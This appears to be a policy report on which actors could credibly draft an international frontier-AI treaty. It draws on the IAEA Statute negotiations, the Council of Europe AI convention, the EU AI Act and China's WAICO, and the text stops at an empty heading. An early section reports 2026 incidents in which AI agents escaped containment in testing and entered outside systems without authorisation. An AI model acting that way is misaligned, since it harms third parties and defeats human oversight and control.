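# Who could credibly drive the drafting of an international AI agreement

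## What it takes to drive the drafting of an AI agreement

In an international AI agreement, states accept common rules for how they and the companies on their territory build and use AI. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of AI treaty design by Villalobos and Maas, lists the main agreements up to 2024: recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, declarations from government summits at Bletchley and Seoul, a G7 code of conduct, resolutions of the UN General Assembly, the European Union's AI Act, and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. Most of these are not legally binding, and none is a worldwide treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

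The gap became harder to ignore in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) entered computer systems without authorisation. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* covers the main cases. OpenAI disclosed that agents in a July evaluation had escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, although a government review later found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave them internet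 access. All of these incidents happened in testing, before any customer had the systems, so a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to any of them.

Existing controls also proved clumsy. In June a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every user for 18 days. By mid-September the heads of AI companies were publicly warning about the technology, and *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) read those warnings as a demand for urgent international legal work. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026) had suggested in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis.

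If 2026 was a first, mild trial of that idea, it produced proposals but no negotiations. As of early December 2026, the public record shows no state or international body opening talks on a binding frontier-AI treaty. The proposal that went furthest in form came from Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who in September suggested a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detail to later protocols (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Governments and companies joined the French-led Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes it as non-binding. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December to build support for a dialogue in May 2027. The closest thing to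 treaty talks concerns a different subject, autonomous weapons, and even there states extended their talks by two years on 21 November without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### Six drafting roles

Drafting a treaty involves several jobs. The convenor invites the states, and in doing so settles who takes part and what they discuss. The host supplies the venue, interpreters and entry visas. The chair runs the sessions, judges when a compromise is ready and often proposes it. The penholder, a state or small group, writes the text that the others negotiate. The penholder has the most influence over the result because everyone else must argue for changes to the existing text.

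The other two jobs get less attention. A treaty on a technical subject needs someone to write its thresholds, tests and measurements, usually in an annex that the parties can amend more easily than the main text. A secretariat has to collect governments' comments, circulate drafts and, after signature, prepare the new institution to start work.

One actor rarely does all of this. The United States came about as near to it as any state could with the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the mid-1950s, and it still had to hand over part of the work. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Some governments called in 2026 for a similar body for AI. Villalobos and Maas warn that proposals for AI institutions tend to rely on cursory analogies with existing bodies and skip how to design the treaty,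 which is a reason to follow the drafting of the IAEA Statute stage by stage.

### The IAEA Statute, 1954–1956

President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. On 19 March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador an outline of a statute. The Soviet government would not discuss it without a prior ban on the use of nuclear weapons, and on 1 May the United States told Moscow that it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation.

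The group that drafted the IAEA's statute was very small. The U.S. State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account from 1956, records that the Americans went first to the British and the Canadians, then brought in France, Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal. The last four were chosen mainly for their uranium. Within this group of eight, the United States, Britain and Canada acted as an informal drafting committee. Fischer's history of the agency dates the first full text, a British draft, to December 1954. The three allies reworked it and showed it to the other five in March 1955. On 22 August 1955 the State Department sent the result to the 84 states that then belonged to the UN or one of its specialised agencies. Ambassador Morehead Patterson, who led the American side, kept the pace up by limiting the statute to a broad constitution and general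 principles, and leaving matters such as the site of the headquarters for the agency to settle.

The Soviet position had meanwhile shifted. On 18 July 1955 Moscow agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Before any political meeting, experts from six countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia) met in Geneva from 22 to 27 August to discuss only how to detect the diversion of nuclear material. The head of the US delegation, the physicist I. I. Rabi, found the Soviet experts unenthusiastic about inspection but no longer dismissive of it. By 1 October the Soviet government supported an agency with custody of nuclear material and its own inspectors. State Department officials thought the Geneva talks might have helped cause that change, though they had no proof.

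The eight had planned to finish the text alone and then ask other states to accede to it. They abandoned that plan after delegations at the General Assembly of autumn 1955 complained that they had no real say. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) quotes Burma's delegate regretting a year earlier that nobody had called on Asia or Latin America to help organise the agency. The eight promised a conference of all prospective members and admitted Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union to the drafting group. Washington sent the invitations just after Moscow proposed an experts' meeting on the charter, and U.S. State Department officials wrote that they did so to stop the Soviet Union from taking the initiative.

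The twelve met in Washington for eighteen sessions between 27 February and 18 April 1956. Beforehand, a joint group from the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission had written a detailed system of safeguards, setting out the minimum the United States would need before it supplied the agency with material. According to Fischer, Ronald Spiers of the US delegation did most of the drafting. The delegation's chairman, Wadsworth (1956), reported confidentially to the secretary of state that contested provisions usually passed by nine votes to three, with India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union in the minority. He expected at least 13 of the 23 members of the future Board of Governors to side with the United States.

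The minority still influenced the outcome. The hardest question was the make-up of the Board, and the meeting broke off for private consultations until India proposed a formula that combined technical advancement with geographic spread. The twelve adopted it with two added seats, and it still shapes the Board. The Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, suggested a final vote on the whole text so that the twelve could announce unanimity even though four delegations had reservations about parts of it.

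The conference opened at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956 with 82 states and elected João Carlos Muniz of Brazil as president. Fischer notes that the UN supplied the venue and services, but that this was a meeting of the states concerned and not of the UN. The twelve had also written the draft rules of procedure, which required two thirds of the participating states to approve any amendment. The conference approved the Statute on 23 October, and Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts 81 states adopting it. Seventy signed on 26 October, and the Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. Between those dates, a Preparatory Commission of the twelve and six elected states did the groundwork. According to an IAEA meeting record, its president was Bernardes of Brazil and its executive secretary was Jolles.

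| Drafting role | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Convenor | The United States, from 1955 on behalf of the group of eight and then of the twelve |
| Host | The State Department in Washington for the drafting; UN headquarters for the conference; Vienna for the agency |
| Chair | Muniz of Brazil at the conference |
| Penholder | The United States, Britain and Canada, then mainly the United States within the twelve |
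| Technical provisions | Three US government agencies, after the six-country experts' meeting in Geneva (the rules went into the Statute's main text, not an annex) |
| Secretariat | The State Department for drafts and comments; the UN for conference services; the Preparatory Commission after signature |

Fischer calls the final Statute essentially the twelve-nation draft, but Bechhoefer and Stein count about half of the amendments that came to a vote at the big conference as successful. Most of these came from states that had no part in the earlier drafting, and they gave the General Conference of all members somewhat more power against the Board. One amendment mattered more than the delegates expected. Thailand proposed that any state might ask the agency to apply safeguards to its own nuclear activities. The more cynical delegates thought this naive because they believed no sane government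 would ask for inspectors, but the clause later became a legal basis for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fischer thinks the United States obviously inspired the amendment, so it is weak evidence that large conferences draft wisely, even though it took a large conference to add it.

The IAEA precedent makes an AI agreement look easier to achieve than it would be. Joining the IAEA obliged a state to pay its share of the budget and almost nothing else. Safeguards applied to states that took the agency's help, and the countries that wrote its statute were the ones with uranium and reactors to offer. A frontier-AI treaty would presumably have to bind the leading states' own companies from the start, and its drafters would be asking for restraint, whereas Eisenhower's negotiators were offering nuclear fuel.

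### Four tests of a candidate

Many governments and organisations are willing to do at least one of the six jobs for AI. Their credibility depends on their technical capacity, legitimacy, neutrality, and access to the major AI powers, the United States and China. Each of these four has a visible sign that anyone can check.

The sign of technical capacity is having staff who can test frontier models themselves. Nuclear negotiators could at least base their arguments on kilograms and head counts; one American task force calculated that a moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. AI is harder to measure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that current assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A drafter who depends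 on companies' own figures cannot tell whether a proposed threshold would catch the dangerous systems or only the large ones.

A candidate's legitimacy shows in a charter, resolution or treaty that gives it the job, and in a membership broad enough that other states will accept the outcome. The General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea of the IAEA in December 1954, but the eight states drafting the agency's statute were still accused of writing everyone's rules in private.

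Neutrality means that both Washington and Beijing find the candidate acceptable. A country's description of itself as neutral matters little until both governments agree. Vienna was chosen over Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro as the IAEA's headquarters partly because it lay on the line between the Western and Soviet spheres and suited both superpowers.

The record shows whether American and Chinese officials have both attended a candidate's meetings. A forum can be acceptable to both governments without ever having brought their officials together. The IAEA's history is a warning of how a major power can be shut out. Secretary of State Dulles refused to join any conference on the premise that Communist China had a special responsibility for world peace, and Washington limited invitations to members of the UN and its agencies, a formula it commonly used to exclude the People's Republic.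 The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India objected but were overruled. China did not decide to join until 1983.

An omission of that kind would matter far more today. *Capability club*, a February 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models, roughly 85% of the total, while all other countries released 13. These figures don't measure the gap between the two countries or how capable each model is, but they do show how little a treaty without them would cover. A treaty among only the middle powers, states with real diplomatic or industrial weight such as Canada, India and Japan, would cover about a tenth of the computing power. Including only one of the two leading countries would hardly be stable either, if Rendall and colleagues are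 right that fear of a rival pulling ahead drives states to cut corners on safety.

Doing well on all four tests is difficult because some of what helps with one hurts with another. A broader drafting group tends to work more slowly. In late 1954 American officials considered adding Brazil and India to the drafting group and recognised that this would win the text more support. They held back, partly because they felt that even eight countries were "somewhat large" for drafting work. They had a text to circulate by the following August, but then had to reopen it. The autonomous-weapons talks are broader but slow. Most countries there favour work toward a treaty, activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complains that the talks are in their fourteenth year. Adding states also makes it harder to agree on the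 subject itself. Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments' ideas of what makes AI dangerous diverge sharply, above all between the developed and the developing world.

Few potential drafters are both technically capable and neutral. The people best able to examine frontier models mostly work in the countries that build them, or need access from those countries' companies. When the IAEA Statute was negotiated in 1956, the safeguards came from US agencies, and India's delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that they would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that took the agency's help. Delegates from countries without frontier models could be expected to object in much the same way to an annex written in Washington or Beijing. Neutrality also does not bring influence over the text. Austria was acceptable to both superpowers and got the headquarters,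 but it was not among the twelve countries that wrote the Statute.

How much a weakness matters depends on the job. A host needs the consent of both China and the United States, but it can do without a testing laboratory. A supplier of technical annexes can have a partisan reputation if the other side's experts can examine its work, roughly as the Geneva meeting of August 1955 allowed. A penholder most needs access to the two powers, since even a good text remains only a proposal if either refuses to discuss it. A convenor can start without a broad mandate, as the United States did in 1954, but it may have to accept wider participation later. In that case, the United States had to accept four more seats in the drafting group and a conference of 82 states.

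## Europe since 2019: the Council of Europe treaty and the European Union

The only binding international treaty on AI so far came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states. The Council is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to both. Countries outside Europe had joined its earlier conventions on cybercrime and data protection, and its ministers cited this when they made AI a priority in July 2019. The AI treaty that followed is the best available evidence of how governments today behave when they write AI law together.

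### Drafting the treaty, 2019–2024

In September 2019 the ministers set up an ad hoc committee, known as CAHAI, to examine whether a treaty was feasible. Only member governments could vote, but observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan took part, as did the EU, UN bodies, companies, academics and NGOs. The fullest account of the process, Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), draws on interviews with seven people, most of them participants. By December 2020 the committee had compared a new treaty with two easier options, updating old conventions or issuing a non-binding text, and had recommended the treaty. A public consultation in 2021 showed broad support for binding rules but disagreement over whether they should cover private companies, which lasted almost to the end of the talks.

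A new Committee on AI, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over in 2022 and was instructed to negotiate the text. The Council of Europe lists the participants as its 46 members, the EU and 11 other states. Five of the 11 have observer status with the organisation (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), and the other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. China, India and Russia were absent. Another 68 people represented civil society, universities and industry.

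The EU delayed the start of negotiations. The European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, was still steering its own AI Act through the legislature and had no authority to bargain in Strasbourg until November 2022. Hoxtell's interviewees said that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had that authority. Serious negotiation began in spring 2023 and ended in March 2024, about six months after the original deadline. On 17 May 2024 the ministers adopted the text as a framework convention on AI, covering human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

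The negotiations took about a year. That was quick, but the participants were mostly like-minded democracies building on three years of preparatory work, and they still had to make substantial concessions to agree.

In September 2022 the committee created a Drafting Group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The group admitted non-members such as the United States but excluded civil society, including the NGOs. Six organisations, among them AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked to join the group or at least observe it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states' delegations favoured closer observation by non-state groups, but the committee upheld its decision in January 2023. Schneider arranged for the full committee, including observers, to meet before and after each drafting session and to receive the new wording, with reasons for it, within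 a few days.

Accounts differ on who wanted the drafting closed. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a Euractiv report, based on anonymous sources, that the United States asked for a closed group to keep countries' positions private, and that the secretariat wrote the proposal into the minutes as though the committee had agreed to it. Later minutes treat it as a proper decision, but the same secretariat wrote them. Hoxtell writes that the Commission initially preferred an open process but gave way after some EU governments sided with Britain and the United States. Officials told him that leaks had been complicating the talks. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that drafting in a closed group contradicted the committee's own terms of reference.

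The United States had no vote, but it and the European Commission set much of the agenda. CAIDP, which campaigned for a stricter text, objected in *The CoE Convention on AI* that non-members had played a decisive role from the start. That is a fair complaint about a European human rights body, but the same influence is encouraging for a frontier-AI treaty, since it shows that the United States will work hard on a text in a forum where it can't vote.

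### Companies and national security

The hardest question was whether governments would have to apply the treaty to private companies. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on AI used by public bodies or by contractors acting for them. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the negotiators had little authority to promise more. They proposed an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover public bodies and each state could choose to extend it to companies. The Commission proposed an "opt-out", with companies covered unless a state exempted them. This matched the AI Act, which already regulates both public bodies and companies.

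The dispute over whether the treaty should bind companies peaked at a plenary on 23–26 January 2024. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate in which the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that did. In an open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, NGOs asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, had also long wanted the treaty to cover companies.

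The compromise is in Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private activity, a party "shall address risks and impacts" and must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change that declaration at any time. Hoxtell reads this as a victory for the opt-in, and on substance he is mostly right, because "other appropriate measures" could mean almost anything. The wording still goes further than the original American position, since no party may ignore the private sector altogether. The Commission also won the requirement that states explain their choice publicly.

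The declarations so far show how much choice the clause leaves each party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three of them. Norway will apply the full obligations to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. The United States signed without a declaration, which the treaty allows because a state may wait until it ratifies to make one.

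In Hoxtell's account, the Americans argued for covering national security uses and the EU insisted on exempting them. EU member states keep control of their own security and had just fought to remove it from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to discuss it. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also attributes the exemption to the Commission's wish to align the treaty with the AI Act. The American motive is less certain. Hoxtell reports that the Americans saw security obligations as a way to keep out governments that disrespect human rights, such as China's, which could not accept them, but his source is an NGO representative, not an American official.

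The final text excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. NGOs called this a blanket cover for abuses. But they won a clause stating the understanding that such activities comply with international law, including human rights law. They also helped secure the duty in Article 16 to assess AI systems' effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

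Much of the softening came through small changes in wording. In June 2023 the Euractiv article *EU's AI ambitions at risk* reported that some governments wanted to turn established rights, such as data protection and non-discrimination, into general "principles". The drafts support this in at least one place. A Council of Europe draft from December 2023 offered several bracketed versions of a line in the preamble, and all the visible ones referred to a "right to the protection of personal data". The final preamble refers only to "the protection of personal data".

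The most important exemption for frontier AI drew less argument. Civil society groups wanted firm duties during research and development, but governments feared that these would stifle innovation. Article 3 therefore excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The 2026 incidents with escaped agents all happened in testing. A lawyer could argue that an agent opening files on a government health portal falls under the exception, but the treaty has no specific rule for such a case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duty directed at general-purpose models by doing so.

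### One ratification

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, as LexBlog explains. By late October 2026, more than two years after the treaty opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, those three must come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

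Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) cites Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting rights-based AI rules as soon as they sign, whereas ratifying takes parliamentary time and legal changes at home. Ratification would also start up the Conference of the Parties, a body of member governments that would interpret the treaty and monitor compliance. Signing carries a modest duty, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids signatories to defeat a treaty's purpose. The EU had less to lose than most, since it could point to the AI Act as proof of compliance.

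The Biden administration signed the convention, but Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify it. The number of other signatories is growing slowly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) found that no country outside the rich countries and Europe's neighbourhood had signed by July 2025, although five Latin American states had helped to draft the text. Uruguay signed in September 2025, and Albania, Armenia and North Macedonia signed in 2026.

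Formally, governments could add frontier AI to this treaty instead of starting another, because its preamble allows for supplementary instruments and the Conference of the Parties can consider them. But the conference does not exist until the treaty is in force, and a protocol (an additional agreement under the treaty) would have to work around the exclusion of defence and most research. China would be very unlikely to choose the treaty as the starting point. It is based on human rights and democracy, and China would need the unanimous approval of the existing parties to join. A member of the negotiating committee's bureau, the small group that steered its work, also told Hoxtell that the convention could serve as a tool in the contest with rivals such as China.

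### The EU at the negotiating table

When the EU negotiates a treaty, the Council of the EU, where member governments sit, authorises the talks and sets guidelines, and the Commission negotiates. The European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes the agreement. For the AI convention, the Commission brought officials from the EU's fundamental rights agency and its data protection supervisor, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024). Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU took 20 months to go from signature to ratification, even though its own law already covered the treaty's substance.

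The limits of the Commission's mandate matter more than the delay. In January 2023 EU representatives told the committee that the Commission could negotiate only on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, meaning fields where member states have given up the right to act alone. That suited a treaty about products and rights. A frontier-AI agreement would probably deal with cyberattacks, military use and inspections of sensitive sites. The Commission could not speak for France or Germany on those subjects without new authority from all the governments concerned, so it would be of limited use as a drafter.

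The EU does have law that already applies to frontier developers. Under the AI Act, general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these duties. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little record yet of how well officials use them.

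They also depend on access to models that other countries build. That access can disappear quickly, as it did in June 2026 when Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) links the cutoff to European anxiety about dependence on the United States, and describes Mistral, the French company widely seen as Europe's top developer, as lagging behind American and Chinese rivals. The agenda for that summit, in Dublin on 13 November, listed competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" first and international cooperation on governance last.

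### How far the AI Act travels

European officials have claimed from the beginning that the AI Act would spread beyond the EU. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the Strasbourg treaty, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the Act "goes global". The EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025) repeats the Commission's claim that the Act sets a global standard.

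There is some evidence that the EU's AI Act has influenced rules elsewhere. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* finds the Act's risk-based approach in the convention, where duties grow with the severity of possible harm. Some national measures are somewhat similar. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, and the bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 sorts systems by risk. These similarities don't prove copying, since sorting by risk is an obvious way to regulate and other industries did it long before AI. Canada and Japan are clear counter-examples. Canada's AI bill, which also singled out high-impact systems, died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, and Japan's 2025 law relies on cooperation and has no penalties for companies. The convention is mixed evidence, because the EU got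 its vocabulary into the text but lost on the obligations of companies, the part of the Act that matters most to frontier developers.

Events in 2026 weakened the EU's case for the Act. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed postponing them in its Digital Omnibus package. Talks between the governments and Parliament broke down in late April, chiefly over whether to exempt AI inside products like toys, cars and machinery from the Act's extra requirements. Privacy and civil rights groups saw the package as a rollback presented as simplification, The Next Web (2026) reported. The two sides eventually agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's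 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten EU countries, including Germany and France, have also pressed for lighter rules on industrial AI.

A government wondering whether to copy the Act can now reasonably wait to see whether Europe applies it. The delay matters less for a frontier-AI treaty, because it concerns particular uses of AI, and the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act received its official reference on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). That was more than two months after the first high-risk duties were originally meant to start. The standard, which is voluntary but gives companies that follow it a presumption of compliance, covers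 only quality management. If 27 countries with a common legal system take this long over one standard, a worldwide annex on testing dangerous capabilities will not be quick to draft.

### A regulator of American companies

The best-known objection to a European penholder is that Europe regulates the companies in question. On 24 January 2024, during the deadlocked plenary, American trade groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) urged him to keep binding standards for industry out of the treaty, called EU technology laws discriminatory, and warned against handing American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". The letter conflates the Council of Europe with the EU, whose laws the Council has no part in enforcing, and its signatories had an obvious interest. But the US government has since taken up the complaint. Vice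 President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that Washington was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

The usual reply is that the Act applies to anyone selling in the EU, whether American, Chinese or French. This does little to reassure Washington, because nearly all the strongest models on the European market come from American companies. The Council of Europe negotiations in Strasbourg offer a better reply. The United States negotiated there with the Commission for over a year, while the EU was finishing the AI Act, and signed the resulting treaty on the first day. It did not need a neutral counterpart, only a text it could accept, and a Swiss chair helped the two sides agree on one.

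This reply is weakened by the fact that the Americans signed after largely getting their way on how the treaty covers companies. A frontier-AI treaty could not make the same concession, because it would have to bind the companies. There is no evidence in the record that any American administration would let the Commission write the clauses that bind them, and the present one seems less likely to do so than its predecessor.

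The EU's part in the initiatives of autumn 2026 was correspondingly small. Von der Leyen signed the Call for Control, the appeal that Norway and Finland launched in September, but no EU representative was listed at the November meeting in Paris that produced the Paris Call. The list is weak evidence about EU policy, but the absence is odd for a meeting on AI safety in a member state's capital.

### What each could draft

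The Council of Europe has the strongest drafting record of any candidate on AI. With a mandate from its 46 members, it took a binding text from feasibility study to signature. It has little technical capacity. Its main tool, HUDERIA, is a voluntary method for assessing effects on human rights, which came from work with Britain's Alan Turing Institute and does not test models. Schneider pointed out in January 2023 that the method would be easier to revise later if the committee adopted it itself instead of sending it to the ministers, and the same reasoning would apply to a technical annex. The organisation has shown that it has access to Washington but not to Beijing, and a treaty community defined by democracy can't be neutral between them. Its secretariat could draft legal text on remedies, reporting and final clauses for whoever leads the negotiation of a frontier-AI treaty, and it could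 continue to run its own convention alongside that treaty.

The EU scores higher on technical capacity because it has legal powers over developers, and its 27 governments give it a mandate within the limits of EU competence. Washington does not see it as neutral, and the Strasbourg talks did not show how it would deal with Beijing. It would contribute most usefully to the technical annexes, where other countries' experts could check and dispute its thresholds, incident reports and test results.

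## China since 2023: global proposals and a new organisation

China did not take part in the Strasbourg talks. Over the same years it published its own proposals for governing AI, which began as policy statements and led to a new international organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. China's credibility as a drafter depends on whether other governments would accept a text it wrote.

### Three texts that bind nobody

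Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of states in China's overseas infrastructure programme. No other government signed it, and it is not legally binding, even on China. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for governments to test systems and manage them according to risk, and for developing countries to have a larger say. It opposes "exclusive groups" and barriers to technology. Washington had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before the announcement. The initiative also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, which bears directly on who should draft an agreement.

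In 2024 China took its proposals on developing countries to the UN General Assembly, which adopted its resolution on AI capacity-building on 1 July. More than 140 states co-sponsored the text and the United States supported it. The resolution asks richer countries to share training and technical help with poorer ones, but it is not binding. China then formed a Group of Friends at the UN, which it chairs with Zambia, to maintain attention on the subject. The resolution shows that China can write a text on AI that every UN member will accept. This is only weak evidence that China could do the same for a frontier-AI treaty, because the resolution offered help and placed no limits on any country.

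Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Carnegie (2026) describes it as a thirteen-point road map covering safety and infrastructure, among other things. It too is a Chinese policy document that does not bind other states. Much of it concerns development, but it also supports shared risk testing, as well as the UN scientific panel and global dialogue that the General Assembly created a month later.

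Other governments' endorsements have mostly come in regional declarations. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping centred on China, Russia and Central Asia, supported the UN's core role in AI decisions and welcomed China's capacity-building plan, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists the leaders of nine member states but not the leader of India, which is also a member.

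### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in the same Shanghai speech, as Cao (2025) reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In the year between the proposal and the day the founding agreement was signed, no country formally announced membership, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

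On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as it was now called. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 12 countries from Asia and 10 from Africa. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures at the end of the month, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, put the number of founding members at 38.

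WAICO has started faster than the Council of Europe's convention did, and with a different set of countries. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU member signed in July, and Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India chose to stay out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. By UN population figures, their share of the world's people is closer to two fifths, and China alone accounts for more than a third of the members' combined population.

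The agreement gives WAICO a Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists three priorities for WAICO: building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. Kazakhstan's public notice on the draft agreement mentions common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, "exclusively for civilian purposes". None of these summaries mentions a duty to restrict, test or report on an AI system. Ma expected guidelines to come first, but they now look like one task among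 several.

China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, which made China the first state to ratify, less than four months after signing. Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, reported on 18 November that the Russian government had accepted it too. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree, and may have confused the two.

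The organisation's permanent seat will be in Shanghai. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership, and in November Guo still described getting it running as a future task. Neither named a secretary-general or mentioned staff. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), found little public information on its funding. She calls it "an institutionalized container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and thinks it is wrong to see it mainly as a norm-setting body. The first concrete pledges fit her reading. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, about a thousand a year for the whole developing world.

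### The case for a Chinese drafter

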